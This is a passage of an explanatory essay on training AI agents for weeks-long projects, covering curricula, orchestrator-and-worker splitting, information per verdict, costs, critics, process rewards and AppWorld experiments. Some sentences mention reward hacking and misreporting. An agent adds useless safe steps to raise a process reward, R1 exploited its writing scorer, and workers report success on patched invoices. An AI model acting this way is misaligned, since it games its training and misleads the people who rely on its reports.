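1. If the verifier scores only complete attempts, an update's ratio of signal to noise is proportional to $N s_H$, where $N$ is the number of attempts in the batch and $s_H$ is the chance of getting all $H$ steps right.
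2. Before training, $s_H$ shrinks exponentially with $H$. To keep the signal usable, $N$ has to grow exponentially. The possible improvement per update shrinks exponentially too, even with unlimited attempts.
3. A curriculum trains on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. It moves on only when the agent gets the current step right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ still reaches the success rate the developers want.
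4. At every stage the agent therefore gets through the earlier steps reasonably often, and a batch proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/H$, the batch grows only in proportion to $H$.

Suppose developers want an agent to finish half its migrations. With 20 decisions, it has to get each one right 96.6% of the time, and $1/\varepsilon$ is about 29. With 100 decisions, the figures are 99.3% and 145. An agent that starts out getting each decision right 80% of the time and trains on whole projects needs batches in proportion to $1/s_H$, which is 87 for 20 decisions and 4.9 billion for 100. These figures leave out constants, so 29 and 87 are too close to tell apart, but no plausible constant would make up the difference between 145 and 4.9 billion. If each stage takes a similar number of updates, the total practice grows with the square of the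 length, as it did when Salimans and Chen moved their agent backwards along a recording.

The proof assumes that the agent already gets each step right some of the time once the earlier steps are right. If the agent never doubts a clean result, a curriculum will get it to day 12 but no further. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps earlier skills while it learns later ones, which seems reasonable when every long task contains the short ones. To keep the mathematics simple, the proof gives each position in the chain its own parameters, so practice at one position doesn't affect the skill specific to another.

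For real projects, the hardest assumption to meet is that the verifier can tell at every stage whether the first $k$ steps are right. A chain of school questions can be checked after any question, because each has an answer. If the migration stops at day 7, no test can show whether it is on course, because the code converted so far is useless and the engineer's most useful result is knowing that the conversion tool doesn't work. Motwani and colleagues find that scoring every step reduces the practice needed as much as the curriculum does. That makes sense, because both require knowing what a correct beginning looks like.

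Training backwards from a recording requires only the final check, along with the recorded states. Developers can do without a recording by training forwards, but they then need a test for every shorter version of the task. Instead of using the opening days of a large project as the shorter versions, they can use separate small projects, each with its own final test. They might start with a database of three tables and one program, then move to thirty tables and a dozen programs. However, small projects may not contain the long-range difficulties of large ones, such as the risk of overlooking one of a dozen programs.

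### Splitting a project instead of lengthening the episode

Dividing a project among several agents is another way to avoid month-long training episodes. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the project into pieces of a day or so, hands them to other agents and joins the results. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that once agents can do eight-hour tasks, such a system should be able to do much longer ones. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that most tasks can be split into eight-hour pieces. If so, the time horizon for well-specified tasks would at some point "just go vertical", except for projects that have to wait for large amounts of computing.

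The arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose a four-week project splits into 20 day-long pieces and an agent finishes each piece half the time, so that its 50% time horizon is one day. In a single pass it would complete all 20 about once in a million tries. If a reliable test tells the orchestrator which pieces failed, and an agent can try each piece up to ten times, the chance that all 20 succeed is

$$\left(1 - 0.5^{10}\right)^{20} \approx 0.98.$$

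However, the test has to be very good. If it lets through 5% of faulty pieces, then about 4.8% of the accepted pieces are wrong, and all 20 pieces are right only 38% of the time, no matter how often the agents retry. The plan also limits the success rate. An orchestrator that leaves out a necessary piece half the time will fail at least half its projects, even if its workers are perfect.

Training on shorter tasks may suit work in AI companies. The LessWrong post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* calls it plausible that such work splits into smaller tasks unusually well, and offers a guess that few projects there last much longer than a year and most last less than half a year. If so, agents could become much better at AI research before they can run long projects elsewhere.

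A sceptic in the "Bear Case" thread proposed a test for whether a project splits into separable pieces. It does if a clever newcomer could take over after a short talk with the person who had been working on it and a look at their notes. The commenter expects future models to manage projects like this. Many others depend on a mass of connected details that exist nowhere on the internet, such as who wants what, which parts of the code rely on each other, and what somebody has already tried. A person absorbs these over weeks. The commenter uses the same distinction to explain why models do well on self-contained programming puzzles and less well on large existing programs.

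The migration would pass the test on some days and fail it on others. Bob could rewrite one of the eleven known programs on day 10. He could also take over on day 8 if the engineer had written down that the converted code rounds some amounts wrongly and that she had spent two days failing to fix it. But she would have had to recognize that she needed to write this down. Ruthenis argued in the thread that even when a project could be split cleanly, the people working on it don't know that in advance, and they have to judge at every step what to keep and what to discard.

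Choosing the pieces may therefore take the same skill as doing a long project. An orchestrator could assign the eleven programs, receive eleven passing results and never learn of the twelfth. If workers each patched a few invoices and reported success, the orchestrator would have to notice that the faults had a common cause and that the approach was wrong. Another commenter compared the arrangement to a bureaucracy, saying that working offices have employees who ignore badly defined assignments and do what is useful, and managers who understand that this is necessary.

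Splitting still makes training easier because the orchestrator has far fewer decisions to get right before its first success. It might take a few hundred actions in a project where the engineer took 9,600. But it can be scored only after the workers have finished, so each episode uses a whole project's worth of computing. Developers can train the workers on day-long tasks alone, but they still have to train the orchestrator on projects.

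### Do people learn it from short tasks?

People may not learn to do long projects from short ones either. A LessWrong commenter who taught philosophy courses as a graduate student noticed that students struggled with a long paper that required serious reading, partly because they had written only three-paragraph essays before. The commenter argued that people who do research projects well have usually done a few of similar length. They may need only a few, but this is because people learn most things from few examples.

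Another participant in that discussion partly disagreed. People often take on something bigger than anything they have done and learn how to do it as they go. Today's models are much worse at this because they need far more experience to learn a new skill.

Both observations suggest that an agent trained only on day-long tasks would be missing something, but they are weaker evidence for recording people. A student learns to write a long paper by writing one and getting comments from a teacher, and she has probably never watched anyone else write one from the first note to the last revision. If the comparison with people holds, agents need some practice at full length with informative feedback, and a few dozen recorded projects would be one source of it among others.

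### The record since the prediction

By November 2026, horizons on checkable software tasks had grown from under two hours to roughly a work week, with a doubling time shorter than the six months the optimist in the thread had guessed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the earlier part of this growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. In March 2025, it forecast that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the results carried over to real work. The same month, Ruthenis judged that language models were still as bad at staying on track as they had been in 2022 or 2023. That is hard to reconcile with week-long horizons, so either models have improved at staying on track or the benchmark tasks require less of it than they seem to.

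Ruthenis objected in *A Bear Case* that METR's tasks came in unusually clean settings, where solving the problem properly was also the easiest thing to do. METR's longer tasks since then have the same weakness, because METR still needs to score them automatically.

A real project would be better evidence. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described in July 2026 how he ported it with AI agents in 11 days. Sceptics expected agents to lose track of jobs this large, but a port is close to ideal for splitting into parts. The old program defines what the new one should do, an agent can translate and test one part at a time, and somebody who joins halfway can see which parts are missing. The strength of this evidence also depends partly on who chose the parts. If Sumner did, he supplied the long-project skill himself and the agents needed only day-long skills.

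Ramez Naam reached a much less favourable conclusion in September 2026, reading the horizons on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's own estimates do show a rise, but even in October they put the 50% horizon at no more than a few hours. OpenAI presumably has good reason to train its agents for this work, so if training on progressively longer tasks extended the horizon on all kinds of work, one would expect a longer horizon here. But real research tasks often lack a clear test of success, and the agents may fail for that reason rather than because the tasks are long.

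Growth this fast on checkable tasks makes Ruthenis's stall less likely for week-long work, but it doesn't settle whether the stall will occur for month-long work. Developers could have achieved this growth by lengthening their training tasks in stages, by buying recordings of day-long and week-long work, or mostly by improving the software that splits up a job and keeps notes.

Outsiders can only guess how long the tasks used in training are. In AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, forecasters suppose that training is perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else, because short tasks are cheap and easy to grade. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* instead describes developers starting with shorter tasks and then training models on ever longer ones. Its evidence is METR's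 finding that the length of tasks models can complete keeps doubling. That finding can't help here, because whether training on longer tasks caused the doubling is the point in dispute.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing how many training tasks they used at each length, how many came with demonstrations, and how much computing each doubling took. If the computing needed per doubling rose steeply, that would support Ruthenis's view even if the horizons were still growing. Researchers with an open model could also test this by training an agent on real projects of up to a day, without recordings of anything longer, and counting how often it finishes a week-long one.

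## How much does one weeks-long attempt teach, and can the feedback be made richer?

An agent that sometimes finishes four-week projects can learn from practice, but developers have to pay for four weeks' worth of work to get a single verdict on each attempt. In an October 2025 essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated how little an agent can learn from such a verdict.

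### One bit per attempt

Ord measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail verdict answers one such question, so it carries at most one bit, whether the attempt took a minute or a month.

In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. There are 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so it takes about 16 bits to specify one. Once the model knows which tokens are common, the next token gives it only about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can often guess the next token from the context, each token gives it about 3 bits. Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store some $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and that it learned from about $10^{13}$ tokens, which also comes to about 3 bits per token.

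Reinforcement learning gives a reasoning model far less information per token than pretraining does. DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version wrote about 23,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and training on answers of that length would give one verdict per answer. Agents write even more. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including what it read, and o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million of those tokens. An attempt of that length yields at most one bit, while a million tokens of pretraining text yield about three million bits. Ord quotes Steve Newman, who writes about AI, as saying that one bit of learning per month would be a slow way to train agents for month-long work.

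Even one bit is optimistic for a hard task. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel points out that a verdict carries a full bit only if the agent passes half the time. At a pass rate of $p$, it carries on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The 20-decision migration, with a pass rate of 1 in 87, gives about 0.09 bits per attempt. An agent that passes 99% of the time gets about 0.08, so the last stretch from good to reliable is slow as well.

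A demonstration gives a model more information when the model is less likely to succeed on its own. If the model gives the right answer a probability of $p$, seeing that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. In Patel's example, a model has to complete "The sky is". Suppose it gives "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000. In pretraining, it sees the word and gains about 17 bits. In reinforcement learning, it guesses "halcyon" and learns only that this is wrong. Such verdicts provide about 0.0002 bits on average. Patel also argues, from the way pretraining scales, that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. If so, an agent that begins with very rare successes spends most of its training at pass rates where verdicts provide almost no information.

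### Some bits are worth more than others

Ord lists several reasons to discount his own argument. His figures are upper bounds, and a model may learn much less from a token than the token contains. Much of the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is also hardly worth learning, whereas it always matters whether an attempt at the task succeeded.

Patel adds that pretraining teaches a model what internet text looks like, which is only loosely related to doing useful work. Even text that explains how to do a task rarely includes the thinking that led someone to notice and correct a mistake. A model can also have strengths and weaknesses that no person has, and it learns to work with them only by trying.

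OpenAI's models suggest that the number of bits learned is a poor guide to ability. One forum commenter guessed that perhaps a millionth of the information in o3 came from reinforcement learning, but noted that o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches a narrow range of skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches thousands of subjects that nobody chose. If he is right, an agent could become excellent at migrations from very few bits without getting any better at preparing a budget.

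*How Well Does RL Scale?*, which Ord published eleven days after the first essay, used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning. Raising a model's score on a maths test from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting the model write 100 times as much produced the same gain. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning had looked cheap only because developers started with so little of it. Once it costs as much as pretraining, every further tenfold increase multiplies the whole training bill. xAI's charts suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025.

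Ord wrote that these poor returns are consistent with the shortage of information. A commenter objected that a constant shortage makes reinforcement learning require more computing at every level but can't explain why its returns diminish faster than pretraining's. Ord accepted the objection and offered a partial explanation. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, so each later verdict took more computing. If answers keep lengthening at a steady rate, 100 times the computing allows only about 10 times as many rounds. A curriculum that moves from day-long to month-long tasks deliberately lengthens the attempts, and by this reasoning its last verdicts take about 20 times as much computing as its first.

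In October 2025, Ord expected that a tenfold increase would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning, and that cheap gains would then end. A year later, the longest checkable tasks that agents could finish had grown to roughly a work week. This doesn't refute him, because the growth may have come from longer answers or much more spending on training, but it shows that a shortage of bits had not stopped progress by then.

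### The bill for a four-week project

The cost of a month-long attempt depends on assumptions that nobody has checked at this length. These are the ones used here:

- An agent writes a million tokens for every 1.5 hours of human work, which is Ord's guess. For 160 hours, this comes to about 110 million tokens.
- It writes 100 tokens a second.
- A million output tokens cost $10. This is a round figure for illustration, and a developer that runs its own model may pay much less. It leaves out the text that the agent rereads before each step.
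- An engineer costs $100 an hour.

One attempt then takes nearly 13 days and costs about $1,100. The earlier estimates for the migration assumed an attempt takes one day, which would require the agent to write almost 1,300 tokens a second. The 3,200 attempts that might teach it the migration from the beginning would cost about $3.5 million.

Recording the engineer costs $16,000 in wages, plus the software and someone to check the result. Estimates of the record's size vary a lot. One forum commenter estimates that a person reads or thinks 40,000 tokens a day, or 1.2 million a month, about a ninetieth of what the agent writes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates about 100,000 tokens a day if text and speech are enough. If the record needs screenshots, Epoch assumes 500 tokens a second, or 288 million tokens for 160 hours of work.

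At 3 bits per token, the 1.2 million tokens could hold 3.6 million bits, but most of those bits concern details like the wording of her emails. A fairer comparison counts only the 20 decisions that determine the project's outcome. If the agent would get each one right with probability 0.8, then seeing all 20 made correctly provides $-20\log_2 0.8$, or 6.4 bits. The next table compares this with the information in the verdicts from the agent's own attempts.

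| Agent's chance of getting each decision right | Pass rate | Bits in one verdict | Bits in one recording | Attempts worth one recording | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 0.09 | 6.4 | 71 | $78,000 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.53 | 3.0 | 5.7 | $6,300 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.6 | $1,700 |

At $16,000, the recording is the cheaper source for the weakest agent and the more expensive one for the other two. The two cost the same when the agent gets each decision right about 86% of the time. The calculation overstates the recording's value in one way, because the agent isn't told which 20 of the engineer's 9,600 actions were important. It also understates that value by ignoring the recording's use as a set of starting points, which matters more on longer projects. For a six-week project with 30 decisions, an attempt would cost about $1,600 and a recording $24,000.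 Learning the project from the beginning would take about 28,000 attempts, or $45 million, while learning it from recorded starting points would take about 5,200, or $8 million.

At these prices, practice would cost more than recordings in the example from Rajaraman and colleagues, where reinforcement learning needed about 100 attempts for every demonstration. Those 100 attempts would cost $110,000, about seven times as much as one recording. Practice had seemed likely to be cheaper because it costs only computing.

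Time may be a tighter limit than tokens. Developers could run all 3,200 attempts at once and have the results in 13 days, but they would then adjust the agent only once. Ten successive rounds of 320 attempts would take more than four months. Epoch AI argues that research in general has the same problem, because researchers can try only a few new training methods a year if each takes weeks to test. It cites Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who calls this perhaps the strongest reason to expect slow progress.

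General Reasoning tries to reduce the waiting by training on finished episodes while others are still running, according to ZenML's summary of its talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026). The unfinished episodes then come from an older version of the agent. The company found a lag of up to eight updates acceptable, but an episode that lasts weeks will fall further behind than that.

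### Estimating the outcome before the end

General Reasoning's answer to such episodes is a value function, or critic. The training program gives each action credit for the change in the critic's estimate of success. With invented numbers, the engineer's migration might look like this:

| What happened | Estimate afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | 0.20 | |
| She patches the converted code for two days | 0.10 | −0.10 |
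| She changes the plan | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| She plants a wrong row and finds the skipped table | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| The finance report breaks and she moves the date | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| She rehearses going back | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| The switch succeeds | 1.00 | +0.25 |

The credits always add up to the result minus the first estimate, here 0.80:

$$\sum_t \big[V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)\big]=R-V(h_0),$$

where $V(h_t)$ is the estimate after history $h_t$ and $R$ is the final reward. The two days of patching now count against the agent even though the project succeeded. The agent can also learn on day 12 from the jump in the estimate, without waiting for week four.

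The table also shows a weakness of critics, which assign blame to the day a mistake becomes visible. The report broke on day 16 because the engineer had missed a program in the first three days. The critic had no information about that program either, so it takes credit away on day 16. It would do so on day 3 only if it had learned from other projects that a list of eleven programs is often incomplete.

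The critic learns from finished attempts, so it too needs some successes. If the agent never succeeds, the critic learns to always predict failure. The critic's estimates can also be wrong, which, as ZenML notes, biases what the agent learns. Results with language models are mixed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a method with a critic succeeded on 80.4% of ALFWorld tasks, and R1-Zero's method, which has no critic, succeeded on 77.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method with a critic scored 54.4% and R1-Zero's scored 72.8%. WebShop showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

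Developers can also measure the chance of success instead of learning to estimate it. A method called VinePPO stops partway through a maths answer, lets the model finish it several times, and counts how many endings are right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that VinePPO did better than a learned critic on two sets of maths problems. For the migration, developers would have to save the databases at the end of each of the 20 days and let the agent finish the project 16 times from each point. Grading a single attempt this way would take about 150 full-length attempts, or some $165,000. With 16 endings per day, the estimates would still typically be off by up to 12 percentage points, so only large changes would show.

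### More data did not help until the horizon was shorter

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that critics have particular trouble with long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recordings without practising. They recorded scripted programs controlling the robots for up to a billion steps per task, about 1,000 times as many as usual. In the hardest of the four tasks, a robot arm must move eight cubes into place.

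They tried four standard methods, including behaviour cloning. None solved all four tasks with a billion steps, and all failed completely at the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Using a model 35 times as large helped on some tasks but did not solve them, and nine other sets of changes to the method made little difference.

Park and colleagues blame the way most critics learn, which is by adjusting the estimate at each step towards the estimate at the next step. Errors in later estimates therefore carry back into earlier ones. They tested this on a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 positions. At each position one of two buttons is right, and the other sends the agent back to the start. The critic's errors grew with the distance from the goal. A second critic, whose estimates looked 64 positions ahead instead of one, was much more accurate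 and worked on longer locks.

They then shortened the horizon on the robot tasks in two ways. One had the critic look several steps ahead, and the other had the agent choose an intermediate goal and then the movements to reach it. Each change helped on some tasks. Only a method that combined them made real progress on all four, and it still did not master them all.

A critic for the migration that worked action by action would pass its estimates along a chain of 9,600 links. Jumps of 64 actions would shorten the chain to 150 links, and jumps of a day would shorten it to 20. Training on recordings of long projects without practice could run into the same problem, since a billion recorded steps were not enough until the researchers changed the method. The agents in that research were small networks that controlled robots, though, and a pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge.

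Shortening the horizon can also lose information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even with unlimited data, though it presents this as a limit on a technique that often helps in practice. If developers cut the engineer's month into separate days, day 3 looks fine, with a neat list of eleven programs, and day 16 looks like bad luck. Park and colleagues' best-performing method also assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal within each short segment, but the two days of patching were not.

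### Scoring the steps

OpenAI Five's developers could write its process rewards by hand because they knew that towers matter in Dota. For reasoning, developers usually train a second model to score the steps. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, which needs no human grader. It has the model continue from each step several times and marks the step correct if enough continuations reach the right answer.

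An agent rewarded with the sum of such scores over all steps can raise its reward by adding safe steps that contribute nothing. In the migration, it might write one more harmless test each hour. A method called PURE therefore values a position by the worst step still to come, so that extra good steps can't hide a bad one. Another method, SPRO, removes a step from a solution and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. Its developers report that training was 3.4 times as efficient as with R1-Zero's method.

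DeepSeek, however, tried process rewards for R1 and could not make them work at scale. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay cites this as a sign of how hard it is to find an easier substitute goal that still leads to the real one. An agent could also exploit any learned process reward, as R1 exploited the model that scored its writing.

A rubric gives more feedback at the end of an episode without judging the steps. It is a list of criteria that a program, a model or a person checks separately. Suppose the migration has ten checks, such as "every invoice matches to the cent", and the agent passes each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. Seeing all ten results gives the agent about 7.2 bits on average, and seeing only the total gives it about 2.3, compared with 0.09 from the single verdict. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very precise partial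 score. A rubric also doesn't make credit assignment easier. If the invoices are a cent off, the agent still has to find out which of its thousands of actions caused the error.

### Judging actions after a success

Tan and colleagues let the agent itself judge its actions once the result is known. Their method, HCAPO, works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, and the verifier scores each attempt.
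2. For a successful attempt, the program puts the final result into the agent's instructions and goes back through the actions one by one. It measures how probable the agent finds each action now that it knows how the attempt ended.
3. It divides the score of each action by the average score for the attempt. If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5.
4. Actions with high ratios get extra credit on top of the usual credit for the whole attempt. In a successful attempt, a low ratio never turns into a penalty.

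The agent doesn't have to write anything new for this, so the extra work took only 8.3% of the training time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, while R1-Zero's method reached 77.6% and 66.1%. GiGPO, which compares the actions that different attempts took in the same situation, scored 90.8% and 72.8%, too close to HCAPO's results to show which method is better. HCAPO also shortened the agent's WebShop sessions from about 7.8 steps to 5.8.

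The theory behind HCAPO compares how probable an action is with and without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues could not directly calculate the probability without that knowledge, so they replace it with the average over the attempt. This may reward the wrong actions. Opening a file before editing it is probable whatever the outcome, so it would get a high ratio even though it did not determine the result. Planting a wrong row on day 12 is unusual, and the agent would give it a high score only if it saw how the action led to the finished migration. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the underlying model reasons.

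HCAPO also needs a success to look back from. If all eight attempts at a migration fail, there is nothing to judge.

### Credit from the agent's own summaries

An agent that works for weeks writes more than it can keep in its context, the text that the model can take into account at once. When the context fills up, many agents write a summary and continue from that. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, a paper from Meta dated October 21, use these summaries to assign credit. The agent has to cite the earlier turns that contained important evidence, where a turn is one action and its result. The training program then compares the citations across all attempts at the same question:

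- If at least two successful attempts and no failed one cite matching turns, those turns get more credit.
- If at least two failed attempts and no successful one cite them, they get a larger penalty.
- If both kinds cite them, the extra credit disappears.

One of their examples asks when a certain Catherine died and identifies her only through the birthplace of a man named Franco Silva, so an agent has to look up the birthplace first. If two failed attempts cite a search for Silva's obituary and no successful attempt does, the penalty teaches the agent to avoid that search. Comparing failed attempts with successful ones keeps the agent from earning credit simply by citing everything.

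Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches. They trained on 747 questions and tested on 83. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each agent answered correctly, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 32-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| R1-Zero's method | 33.3 | 27.7 |
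| Best rival method | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |
| Self-Credit without extra penalties for failures | 34.9 | 26.5 |

The lead over the best rival is about five questions for the larger model and seven for the smaller one, which is modest for such a small test. The last two rows are more informative. Citing turns at random removed most of the gain, which means the agent's own citations point to useful turns. Without the extra penalties for failures, the smaller model learned to keep searching and never settled on an answer.

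The method relies on matching turns across attempts. Yin and colleagues treat two searches as the same if they return largely the same documents, and they assume that each turn contributes to the result independently. These conditions suit research questions but not a migration, where no two attempts would break the converted code in the same way, and where the change of plan on day 8 was right because of what had happened on days 4 to 7.

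### From forty turns to 9,600 actions

Self-Credit's agents took an average of 38 to 39 turns per episode, which is long for this research. Zhang surveyed 69 papers published up to July 2026 and found that researchers had tested credit-assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns. Agents that fix real software bugs routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more, and the engineer's migration takes 9,600, about 250 times as many as a Self-Credit episode. Yin and colleagues cite a project that trained agents on games of more than 100 turns. OpenAI Five's critic connected actions to consequences thousands of steps later, but OpenAI Five learned from tens of thousands of years of play.

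According to Zhang, the credit assigned to each action gets noisier in proportion to the number of turns, so with one verdict for 100 turns, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than for a single written answer. In one experiment that Zhang cites, agents trained with a single verdict repeated themselves because the training did not distinguish useful actions from redundant ones. Zhang expects that agents on very long tasks will need several levels of planning, each with its own credit, and says that current methods usually have two.

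More practice can't always show which actions deserve credit, however. Zhang proves that a record of an agent's text, actions and results may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the agent moves the switch date whenever a colleague phones with a warning, the software doesn't record the calls, and every project succeeds. The record doesn't reveal whether moving the date saved the projects with a warning or was a needless delay that happened to do no harm. Developers can find out by restoring the project to the moment before the decision and trying the alternative, but they can't return a colleague to an earlier state. Recordings of people have the same limitation.

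It is also unclear whether developers should spend a budget on many attempts with one crude verdict each, or on fewer attempts with careful credit for the steps. Zhang found no paper that compares the two systematically and guesses that careful credit helps more as tasks get longer. The comparison would be useful when an attempt costs about $1,100. The existing studies are hard to combine because they use different models and tests, and only 10 of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full include repeated training runs. None of this work tests credit assignment on a project that lasts weeks, so nobody has shown that a critic can predict on day 8 whether a migration will succeed, or that an agent's citations still point to the right actions after several hundred summaries.

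Patel suggests that better verdicts may be the wrong thing to look for. Somebody who has founded several companies has learned a great deal, mostly from what she saw along the way and very little from finding out whether each company succeeded. The engineer likewise found out within minutes of planting the wrong row that her script skipped a table. An agent could learn from such surprises if developers trained it to predict what each command will return, much as Dreamer's world model learns to predict what happens in a game. On day 12 it would predict that the script reports the planted row, see a clean result instead, and be able to learn from the error eight days before the verdict.

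## What happened when agents were trained with and without demonstrations?

Some research groups have trained language-model agents with practice alone, and others have given them demonstrations first. The tasks took the agents from a few minutes to about twelve hours, far less time than a four-week migration. But the trials show what a demonstration adds when an agent can already do part of the work.

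Groups have trained agents both with and without demonstrations on AppWorld, a set of errands in nine simulated apps, including a payment service, a phone and a music player. In one errand, the user owes Alice and Bob money for a trip to Maui, and the agent has to find their text messages, work out the amounts and send the payments. The agent writes a few lines of code, reads the output and writes more. A program then checks that the agent made the required changes and no others. AppWorld has 90 errands for training, 168 in its normal test and 417 in a harder test that includes apps the agent never saw in training.

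### Practice alone on everyday errands

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) used only 72 of the training errands, which are variations on 24 scenarios. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. In each round, the model attempted an errand six times, and its reward for each attempt was the share of the final checks it passed. Training with their algorithm, LOOP, raised its score from 39.2% to 71.3% on the normal test and from 21.0% to 45.7% on the harder one. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model with no AppWorld training, scored 61.9% and 36.7%.

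They also trained the model on a kind of demonstration. AppWorld comes with solution code for its errands, which they cut into steps for the model to imitate. The resulting model scored 6.2% on the normal test, far below the untrained model. A likely reason is that the writer of a finished solution already knew which function to call and what the answer would look like, so a model that copies the solution learns to act as if it knew too. This result is discouraging for developers who hope to reconstruct the engineer's month from her finished files, but it is only weak evidence about training on a real recording.

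Through practice, the agent learned habits that the solutions probably left out. After training, it read the apps' documentation 4.7 times per errand, up from 3.0, and gave up after a failed call about a third as often. Words like "assuming" became about 30 times rarer in its reasoning. When asked to send payment reminders to the user's roommates, the untrained model guessed who they were and reminded the wrong people, while the trained one looked them up in the phone's contacts. The agent learned to check instead of guessing without anyone showing it how, and doubting a clean result on day 12 is a harder version of the same habit.

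Chen and colleagues think the variety of the agent's attempts kept it from memorising the errands, which was a risk with so few. When they ran the trained agent 100 times on one errand, it succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of calls.

### CANOPY

Pu and colleagues built their training method at Alibaba around the formula for mixed groups. They call it CANOPY. One round goes like this:

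1. Qwen3-14B, a model with less than half as many parameters as the one Chen and colleagues used, attempts all 90 training errands 32 times each. An attempt can run to 50 turns.
2. An attempt earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The program throws out attempts that the simulator itself crashed, so a server fault never counts as the agent's mistake.
3. The program scores the attempts in each group of 32 against one another, as for R1-Zero, and makes a single update from all 2,880 attempts. It then discards them.
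4. A small penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the agent's attempts varied.

Training ran for 90 rounds, or 259,200 attempts, and took 42 hours on 64 chips. It included no demonstrations of the errands. The table shows the percentage of errands completed and, for the untrained model, also the percentage completed at least once in four tries.

| Agent | Turns allowed in the test | Normal test | Harder test |
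|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, average of four runs | 100 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| Untrained, at least one success in four | 100 | 58.9 | 37.7 |
| Trained, average of four runs | 50 | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| Trained, average of four runs | 100 | 83.2 | 66.1 |
| Trained, the run submitted to the leaderboard | 100 | 86.9 | 67.6 |

The agent topped the leaderboard in February 2026 with 86.9%, but that score came from a single run, so 83.2% is the better estimate. Pu and colleagues compare that with the untrained model's 58.9% and conclude that practice added abilities the untrained model could not have matched with more tries. Four tries are too few to show this, because Yue and colleagues' base models needed many more to catch up with their trained versions.

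Pu and colleagues limited the agent to 50 turns in training, then allowed it 100 turns and nearly twice as much text in the test. The higher limits added about 4 points on the normal test and 11 on the harder one, so the agent could use more turns and text than it was allowed in training. The tasks did not get longer, though.

They also repeated the training six times with one thing changed each time, and tested the results with 50 turns:

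| Change | Score on the normal test | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit for passing some of the checks | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Long attempts count for no more than short ones | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Hardest errands left out | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 attempts | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two smaller updates per round | 62.1 | −17.4 |

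Chen and colleagues left out the hardest tasks, but Pu and colleagues found it useful to keep them. Late in training, the agent almost always succeeded at the easy tasks, so only the hard ones still produced groups of attempts with both successes and failures. Partial credit made little difference either way. Richer feedback may matter less for an agent that already succeeds fairly often.

These comparisons rest on one training run each, and the largest ones have other weaknesses. The run with groups of 8 made only a quarter as many attempts in total, so it may have done worse just because it practised less. Pu and colleagues call testing this the most important open check on their claim. The run with two updates per round differed from the main run in several ways, and they don't claim to know which one mattered.

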